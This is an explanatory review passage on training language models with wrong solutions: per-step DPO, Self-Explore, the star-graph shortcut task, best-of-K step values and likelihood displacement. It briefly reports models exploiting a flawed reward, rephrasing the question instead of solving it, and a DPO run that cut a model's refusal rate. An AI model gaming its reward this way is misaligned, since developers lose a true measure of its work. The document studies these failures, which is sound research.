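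Sometimes the strongest direction clearly encodes the task itself. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took models trained by reinforcement learning and kept only the strongest direction of each weight change, scaled up to the size of the full change. These directions alone recovered about 99% of the reasoning performance on average, so blocking them would presumably have removed most of what the models had learned. Supervised fine-tuning needed more directions to produce its gains, so GRASP is less likely to destroy those gains.

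Even in supervised fine-tuning, the task can be hard to distinguish from a trait. If every solution applies the same method, the task is as coherent as any persona, and GRASP may block the method. An unfamiliar task, such as the puzzles with large letters built from keyboard characters, poses a similar problem because it causes large updates by itself. A required answer format that is new to the model might also cause large updates.

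Gilligan-Lee and colleagues see it as an advantage that their theorem makes no claim when its assumptions fail. But even then, the algorithm finds a strongest direction and blocks it. They advise developers to inspect that direction and check whether a gap between strong and weak directions recurs across layers and training runs. A stable gap would show that something in the data is coherent, but not whether it is spurious.

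To find that out, someone has to block the direction and then test the model for both the task and the suspected trait. So GRASP can find a direction without labels, but a developer still needs some idea of what to test for. A search for changed behaviour could help, such as the one in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), which compares OLMo 2's activations before and after DPO.

Among shortcuts in worked solutions, the 200-dollar claim in the wallet solution fits the assumptions poorly, because such claims occur in only some solutions and take a different form in each. The brisk tutor's voice fits them better, at least if another model wrote the solutions. In rejection fine-tuning the voice is the model's own, so the model already predicts it well and training on it causes only small updates. The strongest direction is then more likely to be part of the mathematics.

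## How can wrong solutions be used to unlearn a bad step?

GRASP would probably miss false claims like the one about 200 dollars, but rollouts can find some of them. Setlur and colleagues use rollouts to decide which part of a solution to penalise. The results of their method, per-step DPO, are the main evidence that training on wrong solutions can undo the harm that correct ones cause.

### Why whole solutions assign blame badly

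DPO compares the log-probabilities of whole solutions, each of which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the solution's steps. It therefore rewards every step of the preferred solution equally and penalizes every step of the rejected one equally, whether or not the step is sound.

Suppose the wallet solution is the preferred answer and the attempt that forgot the parents' money is the rejected one. Training on this pair makes the 200-dollar claim more likely. It also makes the model more likely to halve the 100 dollars after making that claim, as the wallet solution does, and less likely to halve it without the claim, as the rejected attempt does. So the model learns to halve after doubling, the same false connection that fine-tuning on the wallet solution could create.

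Over many pairs, some of this misplaced penalty averages out, because sound steps are more common in correct solutions. But the penalty is less precise for long solutions. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a strong model to locate the first error in wrong solutions, and more than 60% of these errors came after the 50th step. Penalizing such a solution also penalizes at least 50 sound steps, which can be worth keeping. When *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) restarted a model from the sound openings of its own wrong solutions, some of the new attempts reached the right answer.

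### Cutting a wrong solution where it fails

Hwang, Kim and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Self-Explore*. They penalise only the "first pit", the first step from which the model can't find its way back to the right answer. Setlur and colleagues adopted the idea and treat it as a special case of a more general method. Their practical algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample eight wrong solutions to each problem from the SFT model.
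2. Sample five continuations from each step of each wrong solution. Give the step a value of 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and 0 if none does.
3. Find the first step with the lowest value and delete everything after it.
4. Pair what is left, as the rejected text, with a complete correct solution to the same problem.
5. Train on these pairs with the DPO loss, using the SFT model as the frozen reference.

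A wrong solution always ends with a value of 0, so the cut falls at the first step where all five continuations fail. For example, an attempt at the wallet problem might add 2 to the parents' 15 dollars instead of doubling it. It gives the grandparents' gift as 17, adds the two gifts to get 32, halves 100 to get 50, and answers 18. If all five continuations from the first step use the 17 and so fail, the rejected text is only that step. The later steps, which use a wrong number but a sound method, are not penalized. The cut doesn't shorten the rejected text for the attempt that forgot the parents' money, because its error is in the last step.

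With only five continuations, the cut can also come too early. If a model solves a problem only 10% of the time, all five continuations from a sound first step will fail with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. In *Self-Explore*, raising the number of continuations from 4 to 32 moved the average position of the first pit on MATH from step 1.9 to step 3.1, so with only four, the method had often marked steps from which the model could still recover.

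Surprisingly, the more careful search didn't produce a better model. Mistral-7B scored 17.5% on MATH with 4 continuations per step and 17.1% with 32, and its GSM8K score didn't improve either. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a model does better when it avoids steps from which it can succeed but usually fails. If so, the method works partly by steering the model away from risky steps, including some correct ones.

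### Cutting correct solutions too

The algorithm described so far penalises only text from wrong solutions. The complete version by Setlur and colleagues also samples correct solutions, estimates the value of each step, and cuts each solution off after the first step whose value is below a threshold. The text before the cut becomes another rejected answer. In the wallet solution, the cut would ideally fall right after the 200-dollar claim, and the preferred answer would be a different correct solution.

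This is the only part of the method aimed directly at bad steps in correct solutions, but those steps are also the hardest to catch with this estimate. With the invented numbers from earlier, the 200-dollar claim would get a value of 1 in 92% of cases. Setlur and colleagues count the best of five continuations to make the estimates less noisy. This reduces noise by pushing most values close to 1, which also hides steps that do moderate harm.

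Except for one experiment on MATH, their results come from the version that cuts only wrong solutions.

### The link to reinforcement learning

Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on suitable pairs has the same optimum as *advantage-weighted reinforcement learning*. In that method, a model imitates solutions sampled from the SFT model, but each step counts more or less depending on its advantage A, the change it makes to the chance of success:

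$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{sft}}}\left[\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{A(y_i)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

If every weight were 1, this would just train the model to imitate the SFT model's samples. The constant β comes from the DPO loss, and a smaller β makes the weights more extreme. Setlur and colleagues used 0.3 for GSM8K and 0.1 for MATH.

| Advantage | Weight with β = 0.3 | Weight with β = 0.1 |
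|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 3.8 | 55 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.4 | 0.26 | 0.018 |

Suppose that at some point the SFT model is equally likely to write a good step, with an advantage of +0.4, or a bad one, with an advantage of −0.4. With β at 0.3, the optimal model writes the bad step 0.26 / (3.8 + 0.26) of the time, or about 6%. With β at 0.1, it almost never writes the bad step.

The theorem concerns pairs that share an opening and differ only in the next step. The proof assumes that the SFT model generates both candidates, s and s′, and that s becomes the preferred one with probability

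$$P(s \succ s') = \sigma\big(A(s) - A(s')\big)$$

The argument then has three parts. Rafailov and colleagues had already shown that when preferences follow from some reward r in this way, the optimum of DPO is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. Setlur and colleagues apply this result to a single step, with the opening as the prompt, the next step as the answer and the advantage as the reward. This gives

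$$\pi^*(s \mid \text{opening}) \propto \pi_{\text{sft}}(s \mid \text{opening}) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{A(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

Weighted imitation leads to the same formula. A model that imitates weighted samples as well as possible writes each step in proportion to how often it occurs times its weight, which is the right-hand side above. (The theorem as stated describes the sampling of the preferred step slightly differently, but the proof uses this version.)

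In practice, a developer can train with the simple DPO loss without calculating any weights, because the choice of pairs builds the advantages into the training.

Another of their theorems gives a lower bound on the improvement. If we ignore estimation errors and the limited number of problems, the chance of success must rise by at least β log Z at each step, where Z is the average weight under the SFT model. In the two-step example, Z is (3.8 + 0.26) / 2, or 2.03, so the guaranteed rise is 0.3 × log 2.03, or 0.21. The actual rise would be 0.35, since the model now takes the good step 94% of the time. The bound is zero when all the steps a model might write are equally good, because choosing one over another then can't raise the chance of success.

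These results measure how often the model writes a bad step, but they don't show that the model stops depending on it. In the invented numbers for the wallet solution, halving the price right after the 200-dollar claim had an advantage of +0.50, because it brought the solution back toward the correct answer. With β at 0.3, its weight is 5.3, so advantage-weighted training would strengthen the halving after the false claim more than plain imitation does. That is useful if the model has already made the claim. But it leaves the false connection in place, and the model has to learn from other solutions that it can halve the price without doubling it first.

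### Where the practice departs from the theorem

The shared opening matters because its probability cancels out of the DPO loss:

$$\log \pi(\text{opening}, s^+) - \log \pi(\text{opening}, s^-) = \log \pi(s^+ \mid \text{opening}) - \log \pi(s^- \mid \text{opening})$$

Only the two differing steps remain, so training can't penalise the sound steps before an error. The algorithm that Setlur and colleagues print lacks this property because it pairs the cut text with a complete solution that may begin quite differently, so the sound steps before the error still count towards the penalty. In their implementation notes, they mention a pairing rule that matches solutions with the largest edit distance, which favours solutions with little in common. They also describe the data there as following *Self-Explore*, where each pair shares an opening, so it isn't entirely clear which kind of pair they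 trained on.

Even in *Self-Explore*, the pairs differ in more than one step, because the preferred text is a whole correct continuation and the rejected text is only the first pit. Hwang and colleagues compared this way of building pairs with others on DeepSeek-Math-7B. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Preferred text | Rejected text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole correct solution | Whole wrong solution | 74.8 | 34.9 |
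| Correct continuation | First pit and everything after it | 75.9 | 36.8 |
| Next correct step only | First pit only | 75.7 | 35.8 |
| Correct continuation | First pit only | 78.5 | 37.7 |

Not penalizing the steps after the error helped, as expected from the argument about blame. But training on the pairs that best match the theorem, which compare one step with another, improved on ordinary DPO by only about a point. Most of the benefit appeared when the preferred text also contained the rest of a correct solution, perhaps because it gives the model more to learn from. The theorem doesn't cover training on those additional steps.

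The advantages also change when a step's value depends on the best of five continuations. For the 200-dollar claim, the chance of success falls from 0.80 to 0.40 if the model gets one attempt, but only from 1.00 to 0.92 if it gets five. The advantage shrinks from −0.40 to −0.08, and the weight with β at 0.3 rises from 0.26 to 0.77. Even a perfect implementation of the theorem would then do little to discourage this claim. It would mainly discourage steps that almost always lead to a wrong answer.

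*DiffCoT* (2026) raises a different objection, that most step-wise methods train only on partial solutions without errors. A model trained this way has little practice at continuing after a mistake when it makes one in use.

### The eightfold result

Setlur and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B with per-step DPO on synthetic datasets of increasing size. At every size, the models made fewer errors on GSM8K and MATH than they did after SFT or RFT. SFT needed eight times as many synthetic problems to do about as well as per-step DPO, and twice as many to match RFT.

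The factor of eight describes how many problems a developer saves, and the gain in accuracy is more modest. On the curves the researchers fitted to the SFT results, eight times the data multiplies the error by 8^−0.15, or 0.73, on GSM8K and by 8^−0.05, or 0.90, on MATH. An error rate of 40% would fall to about 29% on GSM8K and 36% on MATH.

The method also needs fewer problems but more computation. Eight wrong five-step solutions need 160 continuations in total, five from each of the first four steps of every solution. This can still be worthwhile when problems have to come from an expensive model or when new ones are hard to find.

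The trained models also solved more problems within five attempts (pass@5). This goes beyond what one might have expected from training that used the best of five continuations, which was only that single attempts would become as reliable as five attempts had been before.

Ordinary DPO on whole solutions didn't beat SFT, and it did worse as the number of problems grew. Tuning β couldn't fully prevent the decline. Pairing solutions by the largest edit distance helped somewhat, but still did worse than per-step DPO. So on these tests, simply adding wrong solutions to the training didn't help, and the benefit came from how the researchers used them.

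### How much of this is unlearning?

The eightfold result alone doesn't show that a model unlearned anything, because accuracy can rise for many reasons. The most relevant experiment starts from the model that Setlur and colleagues had damaged by training it on correct solutions with bad steps inserted. They sampled wrong solutions from this model and used them for per-step DPO, and accuracy rose by more than 6 percentage points.

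This shows that the damage, or at least the loss of accuracy it caused, is reversible. But the paper doesn't report how often the model wrote the inserted kinds of step before and after. Per-step DPO also improves models whose training data contained no inserted steps, so some of the 6 points may be the usual gain. Comparing the result with the gain of an undamaged model would have helped separate the usual gain from the repair.

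Q-values give more direct evidence about the steps than accuracy does. After per-step DPO, the average Q-value was higher than after SFT at every position in the solution, while ordinary DPO raised it only at irrelevant steps. The researchers conclude that the model learned to emphasise the critical steps. However, because a Q-value, like accuracy, is based on right final answers, it also rises if the model writes the same steps as before but gets better at finishing or at recovering from a false claim.

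Cutting correct solutions as well as wrong ones lowered the error on MATH further at every dataset size. These cuts target bad steps in correct solutions, so the result fits the idea that removing such steps improves accuracy. But the cuts also gave the model more pairs to train on, and the researchers don't compare this with adding the same number of pairs from wrong solutions.

In *Self-Explore*, Hwang and colleagues assessed the reasoning more directly by having GPT-4 grade solutions to 100 GSM8K problems on a scale of 1 to 5, using a reference solution for comparison. The average grade for logical correctness was 3.86 after RFT, 4.15 after ordinary DPO and 4.28 after step-level training. The difference between the last two is small, and a grader will give better marks to a model that gets more answers right. Isolating bad steps would require grading only the solutions with correct answers,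 before and after training.

Accuracy can also recover without identifying which steps are wrong. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K solutions they had deliberately corrupted. They created 360 versions of the data, with six types of error in different places and amounts. In a third of the versions, the faulty solutions still ended in the right answer. When all the solutions were corrupted, the model solved 13.8% of the test problems within two attempts on average, compared with 43.6% after training on clean solutions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer then brought the model, for every version, to within 2 points of the 60.7% that the same training achieved after a start on clean solutions.

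Fine-tuning on just eight made-up sums with wrong answers gave an even better starting point, at 69.3%. Misra and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning mainly taught the model how to lay out a solution, and that it learned to reason during the reinforcement learning. Like Setlur and colleagues, they measured accuracy, not whether the inserted errors disappeared from the steps. Their long reinforcement learning run also differs greatly from DPO on a fixed set of pairs. But their result means that a recovery in accuracy alone doesn't show that step-level penalties were necessary.

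### Later tests of step-level training

In *Full-Step-DPO*, a separate group (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) later compared step-level and ordinary DPO on more models. They tested Step-DPO, an earlier method in which GPT-4 finds the first wrong step and each pair contrasts it with a correct step after the same preceding steps. These pairs are like those in the theorem, except that the labels come from GPT-4's judgement of correctness rather than from advantages. They also tested their own method, which trains on every step and weights each by a score from another model. The table shows accuracy on MATH in per cent.

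| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

Ordinary DPO again either didn't help or made models worse. Qwen2-7B fell to 20.0%, and its GSM8K score dropped from 88.3% to 27.3%. This looks more like a training failure than the effect of penalizing the wrong steps, so it probably exaggerates the case against whole-solution pairs. Step-DPO did much better than that, but it improved on the starting model by only about a point, and one model got slightly worse.

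On two out-of-domain tests, one of 385 Chinese university entrance problems and one of 272 undergraduate science problems, Step-DPO lowered accuracy in five of eight cases and raised it in two. The differences were mostly around a percentage point, so on tests this small they could be noise. Still, if step-level penalties had removed shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar problems, accuracy should have improved most clearly on these tests.

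Full-Step-DPO improved accuracy in seven of those eight cases. Xu and colleagues attribute its success to the weights. Each step has a score r between 0 and 1, and its weight is proportional to exp(γr) in a preferred solution and exp(−γr) in a rejected one. They set γ to 0.5, so the largest weight in a solution is at most e^0.5, or 1.65, times the smallest. Differences this small seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between Full-Step-DPO and ordinary DPO. How the method selects pairs may also matter, because it chooses the correct solutions with the highest average scores and the wrong ones with the lowest.

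*GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for ordinary DPO, which raised the MATH accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model already trained for long reasoning, from 71.6% to 82.4%. Whole-solution pairs therefore don't always fail. Step-level pairs did better, reaching 86.8%, and GPO's method beat its ordinary counterpart on all seven benchmarks and with all five training algorithms tested.

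Yu and colleagues restate the equivalence theorem, but their method uses advantages differently from per-step DPO. They find the step with the *highest* advantage, restart the model from there, and pair a continuation that succeeds with one that fails. Both solutions share the chosen step, so its probability cancels out and training neither rewards nor penalises it. The method therefore focuses the comparison on what follows an important step and doesn't single out bad steps for removal.

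The choice of step matters. In the reinforcement learning version of Yu and colleagues' method, restarting from random steps gave 79.9% accuracy on MATH, compared with 87.9% for the steps with the highest advantage. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar improvement over random restarts when the model itself identifies the step where it went wrong. Yu and colleagues also got better results with more rollouts per step, up to about 12, whereas *Self-Explore* did not. This makes sense because finding the highest advantage requires comparing values, while finding a first pit only requires checking whether any continuation succeeds.

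Step-level preference training is still in use. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses it as the first stage in teaching a model to correct itself. It is now one of many methods for deciding which parts of a model's output deserve credit. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts 56 of them.

### Replacing the bad step

Yang and colleagues show the model its own wrong solution next to a correct reference solution, and ask it to find the first error and write a single replacement step. They do this because penalizing a bad step doesn't supply a better one, and running rollouts from every step of a long solution takes too much compute.

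One experiment compared three ways of continuing a wrong solution on 334 competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. With 32 new attempts per problem, continuing from the wrong step solved 29 problems at least once. Removing that step and continuing from just before it solved 31, while continuing from a replacement step solved 80. On problems this hard, removing the error barely helped because the model had no good step to put in its place. A method that can only choose among steps the model already writes would have few good ones to choose from.

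Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the correct steps at the start of each wrong solution, followed by the replacement step. This fine-tuning leaves out the error, so the error becomes less likely only because the replacement becomes more likely. After further reinforcement learning, accuracy on a set of olympiad problems was nearly 14% higher than for the original model.

The fine-tuned model did better when its training text kept the sound opening before the replacement step. It solved 202 of 235 problems at least once, compared with 162 when it was trained on the replacement step alone. Adding the rest of a correct solution after the replacement step reduced the number to 111. Yang and colleagues suspect that copying complete solutions narrows the range of continuations a model will try. A full correct continuation worked better in *Self-Explore*, but there it was the preferred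 response in a DPO pair, and the researchers measured accuracy on a single attempt.

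## When do wrong solutions fail to remove a shortcut?

Nobody knows exactly which shortcuts the models had learned, so accuracy on GSM8K and MATH can't show whether per-step DPO removed one. Setlur and colleagues therefore also tested the method on a small path-finding task with a known shortcut. Test error fell sharply for two versions of a model, but not for a third that had trained longer on correct answers.

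### A task with a known shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the task. A star graph has several separate paths running out from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of edges, the central node and the end of one path, and has to write the path between them. In one example from Setlur and colleagues, the edges are 8→3, 3→10, 14→13, 10→1, 17→14 and 8→17, and the model has to get from 8 to 13. The two paths from node 8 are 8, 3, 10, 1 and 8, 17, 14, 13, and the second is the answer.

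Working backwards makes this easy. The only edge to 13 comes from 14, the only edge to 14 comes from 17, and the only edge to 17 comes from 8. But the model writes the path forwards, so it has to work out the whole path before it can choose between 3 and 17. After that choice, it can find the edge that starts with 17, copy the 14, and then copy the 13 in the same way.

During SFT, the model sees the correct 17 when it predicts the 14. It quickly learns to copy the next node from the edge list, which works for every node except the one next to the centre. On a new graph, it picks one of the central node's neighbours at random and follows that path to the end. This gives an accuracy of 50% with two paths and 1/d with d paths.

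Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Their models fitted 200,000 training graphs perfectly but solved only about 1/d of new ones. When the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the centre as the next node, the models followed its path almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

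The hard node remains in the training data, but a model can't easily learn the correct method from it alone. Finding the node takes several look-ups in a row, and one wrong look-up makes the result no better than a guess, so a partly correct method barely lowers the loss. A model can lower the loss more easily by memorising which node comes next in each training graph.

### Three starting points for per-step DPO

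Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 (125 million parameters) on 30,000 graphs with two paths each. They then started per-step DPO from the SFT checkpoints at iterations 60, 200 and 580. The loss on held-out graphs was lowest at iteration 200. By iteration 580, it had risen, although the training loss was low.

They followed the theorem more closely here than in their mathematics experiments. They ran five rollouts from each step and paired partial paths that shared an opening and differed only in the last node. The node with the highest estimated advantage was preferred, and the node with the lowest was rejected. After every update they ran new rollouts with the current model.

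Per-step DPO started from iteration 60 or 200 of SFT sharply reduced both the training loss and the test error, while further SFT hardly changed the test loss. When started from iteration 580, per-step DPO gave the same test error as continued SFT.

The Q-values explain the difference. A model that guesses writes 17, which leads to the goal, half the time, and 3, which doesn't, the other half. Its chance of success is 0.5 before the choice, about 1 after 17 and about 0 after 3, so the advantages are about +0.5 and −0.5. A model that has memorised this graph always writes 17. Its chance of success is 1 before and after the choice, so the advantage is 0, and its rollouts contain no wrong path to penalise. Rollouts on this graph look the same whether the model memorised the answer or worked out the path.

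Per-step DPO probably stopped the model from guessing in the successful runs, although Setlur and colleagues describe those runs as unlearning a memorised token. If each iteration used one batch of 128 graphs, the model had not finished its first pass over the data at iteration 200 and had seen each graph only about two and a half times by iteration 580, so these two earlier versions had little opportunity to memorise. Even the over-trained model would have produced wrong paths in rollouts on new graphs, but the researchers don't report trying this.

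### Conflicting results on the same task

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *PITA* (2025) also tried to correct the shortcut after a model had learned it. The table gives test accuracies from *PITA* in per cent.

| Method | Two paths | Five paths | Three longer paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 49.9 | 19.8 | 33.2 |
| REINFORCE | 49.2 | 13.1 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 37.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
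| RPO | 49.7 | 19.9 | 33.5 |
| Q♯ | 99.9 | 97.0 | 98.6 |
| PITA | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 |

REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method, and RPO, which is DPO with an added SFT term for the preferred answer, did no better than guessing. Q♯ and PITA leave the original model unchanged and train a second model to estimate how well each possible next token will turn out, then use those estimates to steer the original. Their success suggests that the outcomes of the model's attempts contained enough information to find the right path, and that the difficulty was getting the original model to learn it.

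DPO's failure in these experiments doesn't directly contradict Setlur and colleagues. The experiments presumably compared whole paths, and they started from models that had fully learned the shortcut. Neither paper tests per-step DPO, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

Changes to training can also prevent the shortcut without wrong solutions. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to write the path in reverse, even small models trained from scratch solved the task. Hiding the earlier nodes of the answer during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, because the model could not copy from them. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several tokens ahead solves a star graph where ordinary training fails.

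### Shortcuts that never fail in training

If a shortcut gives the right answer to every training problem, it produces no wrong solutions to train on, as the over-trained model illustrates. Whole-solution DPO, per-step DPO and rewards for correct answers all depend on differences in outcome, so none of them can expose such a shortcut. To expose a habit such as always subtracting the discount, a developer has to add problems where that habit gives the wrong answer.

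Training also stalls when every attempt fails. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) used star graphs that a model never solved at first, so all its attempts earned the same reward of zero. Mixing in easier graphs gave the model some successes, and it gradually learned to solve the hard ones too.

In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning can start too early or too late to recover accuracy lost during SFT. They trained a larger model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, to combine the numbers on four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-domain test. During SFT, accuracy on that test peaked early and then fell, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost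 accuracy, but only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, when the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the problems under the training rule. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the need for a balance of right and wrong attempts. Even in that range, reinforcement learning generally didn't beat the early peak, so stopping SFT sooner would have worked at least as well.

Long SFT can also interfere with later training by making a model overconfident, even when it still makes many wrong attempts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model for either 2 or 32 passes over mathematics solutions. The two versions solved 15.2% and 15.8% of the problems in MATH-500, but reinforcement learning improved the longer-trained version much less. The entropy of that version's next-token probabilities was 0.024, compared with 0.184 after 2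 passes, which means that it put nearly all the probability on one token at each step. Reinforcement learning became effective again after the researchers moved the model's weights partway back to their pre-SFT values and fully reset the neurons most responsible for the overconfidence.

However, *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a model that had closely fitted its SFT data still responded well to reinforcement learning in an artificial reasoning task, where too little SFT was the greater problem. So a low training loss doesn't by itself show that a model has trained for too long.

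### When rollouts overrate a bad step

A bad step that sometimes leads to wrong answers can still get too high a value. Setlur and colleagues describe how this overestimate could grow. Suppose a model has learned to reach the right answer on its training problems even after a useless step. The advantage estimated from its rollouts is then high for that step, so training makes the step more common. The model gets more practice at continuing from it, which raises the next estimate further.

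Suppose a model writes a bad step 30% of the time, and the step's estimated advantage is 0.1 higher than the alternative's. With β at 0.1, a round of advantage-weighted training multiplies the odds of the bad step by e, or about 2.7. If the same estimation error recurs each round, the step's share rises from 30% to 54% after one round, 76% after two, and 90% after three.

An error from one unlucky set of rollouts wouldn't have this effect, because the next set would probably correct it. The error has to persist, as it would if the step were harmless on all the training problems. It also grows only if the researchers keep making new estimates with the updated model, as they did on the star graph. On GSM8K and MATH they estimated the values once, so an error could distort the training but not grow. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and report no experiment that measures it.

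### Counting the best of several attempts

The step values that Setlur and colleagues used on GSM8K and MATH, which count the best of five rollouts, are *best-of-K* values with K = 5. If one attempt succeeds with probability Q, then at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability

$$Q_K = 1 - (1 - Q)^K$$

With K = 5, the noise falls, but the drop caused by the 200-dollar claim also shrinks from 0.40 to 0.08.

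Averaging the five rollouts would have been better for this step. The drop of 0.40 would be 1.4 times its standard error, whereas the drop of 0.08 is only 0.3 times.

The best of five is more useful where a model rarely succeeds, because it makes small differences larger.

| Chance of success before and after a bad step | Drop with one attempt | Drop with the best of 5 | Drop with the best of 32 |
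|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 to 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with the same first author, studied the choice of K. It used advantages to guide a 2-billion-parameter model's search for solutions to MATH problems, and best-of-K worked better with K = 4 than with K = 2 or 32. That is close to the K = 5 of the earlier experiments, but those chose pairs for DPO rather than steps during a search.

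*Rewarding Progress* also shows that the model that finishes the solutions can be too strong. Such a model succeeds from almost any step, including one that only repeats the question. Models trained by reinforcement learning with its Q-values as rewards rephrased the question and never solved it.

The original paper recommends a larger K in its main text because it makes the estimates less noisy. But according to an appendix, when K is large, one lucky success among the rollouts can make a spurious step look critical.

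### What the robustness argument and the bound assume

Setlur and colleagues explain the benefits of advantage weighting by comparing it to *distributionally robust optimization*, which aims for a low loss on the worst group of examples because a low average can hide a serious weakness. A model that guesses on the star graph has a loss of 0.69 on the hard node and almost none on the other three. Its average loss is only 0.17, yet half its paths are wrong. Giving the hard node more weight should make the model learn it.

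This is an analogy, and it holds only if the advantage estimates are accurate and something keeps the model from overfitting the training data. The second condition matters because a model that has memorised every solution has no badly fitted group left to improve.

The argument also doesn't fully explain the star-graph result. SFT already makes its largest updates on improbable tokens. Once a model can copy the easy nodes, nearly all the remaining loss comes from the hard node, so it isn't obvious why putting extra weight on that node would work when SFT had stalled.

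The other theoretical support is the lower bound on the gain in the chance of success, J. With the terms for estimation errors and limited data included, it is

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{sft}}) \gtrsim \beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \log Z_j\Big] - \text{overestimation} - \frac{c_0}{\sqrt{D}}$$

Z_j is the average weight of the steps that the SFT model might write at position j, D is the number of training problems, and c₀ depends on how flexible the model is. (The theorem as printed adds the last term, but the proof subtracts it.)

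For the guessing model, the advantages at the hard node are +0.5 and −0.5. With β at 0.1, as in the star-graph experiment, Z is about 74 and the first term is 0.43, close to the largest possible gain of 0.5. For the model that has memorised the graphs, every advantage is 0, so Z is 1 and the first term is 0. The bound therefore does not guarantee any improvement, even though the model still fails on new graphs.

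Several assumptions limit how far the bound applies to shortcuts. The proof assumes that the probabilities in each context can be adjusted separately, so it doesn't account for how a neural network carries a habit from one problem to another. The last term accounts for the limited number of training problems, and would halve with four times as many. But it assumes that the test problems are of the same kind, so the bound doesn't cover a shortcut that fails only out-of-domain. The proof also requires the advantages of the SFT model's single attempts, whereas the experiments on GSM8K and MATH used the best of five.

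### When the preferred answer also becomes less likely

DPO can fail even when every pair correctly identifies the bad step. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' probabilities, so the loss can fall while both answers become less probable. The lost probability then goes to other answers, which may be worse. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*.

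Suppose that at one point in the wallet problem, a model correctly halves the 100 dollars with probability 0.5, doubles it with probability 0.3, and makes some other mistake with probability 0.2. A developer uses DPO, with β at 0.3, to train it to prefer halving to doubling. Afterwards the probabilities might be 0.40, 0.01 and 0.59. The DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.33, but the model now takes the correct step less often.

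Razin and colleagues produced this effect with one-word answers to a single prompt. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. Misplaced credit can't explain this, because a one-word answer has no correct steps to penalise by mistake. Razin and colleagues attribute it to the model's similar internal representations of the two answers, which make it hard to lower the probability of one without lowering the other.

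This effect can make a model less safe. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the preference pairs, both answers were refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose two answers had the least similar internal representations prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term for the preferred answer also prevented it, but filtering the data raised the refusal rate more.

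Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict which pairs would cause displacement, so pairing solutions with very different wording isn't a reliable safeguard. Length mattered more, as the riskiest pairs often had a longer rejected answer and the safest ones a longer preferred answer. The most successful pairs in *Self-Explore* matched a whole correct continuation with a single bad step, so a low risk of displacement may partly explain their success, although Razin and colleagues didn't test mathematics solutions.

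*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that an update raises an answer's probability when the answer wins comparisons more often than the model currently implies. A correct solution that the model already ranks far above the wrong ones can therefore lose probability. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the lost probability tends to go to other answers that were already likely, which in mathematics could be another common mistake. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes changes to the loss meant to prevent displacement.

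The star graph shows why displacement and a surviving shortcut need different remedies. DPO's accuracy was zero with both five paths and three, where guessing would have scored 20% and 33%. *PITA* attributes this to a collapse of the model's probabilities. RPO's extra SFT term prevented the collapse, but accuracy stayed at the level of guessing.

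## What do penalties for wrong answers do in reinforcement learning?

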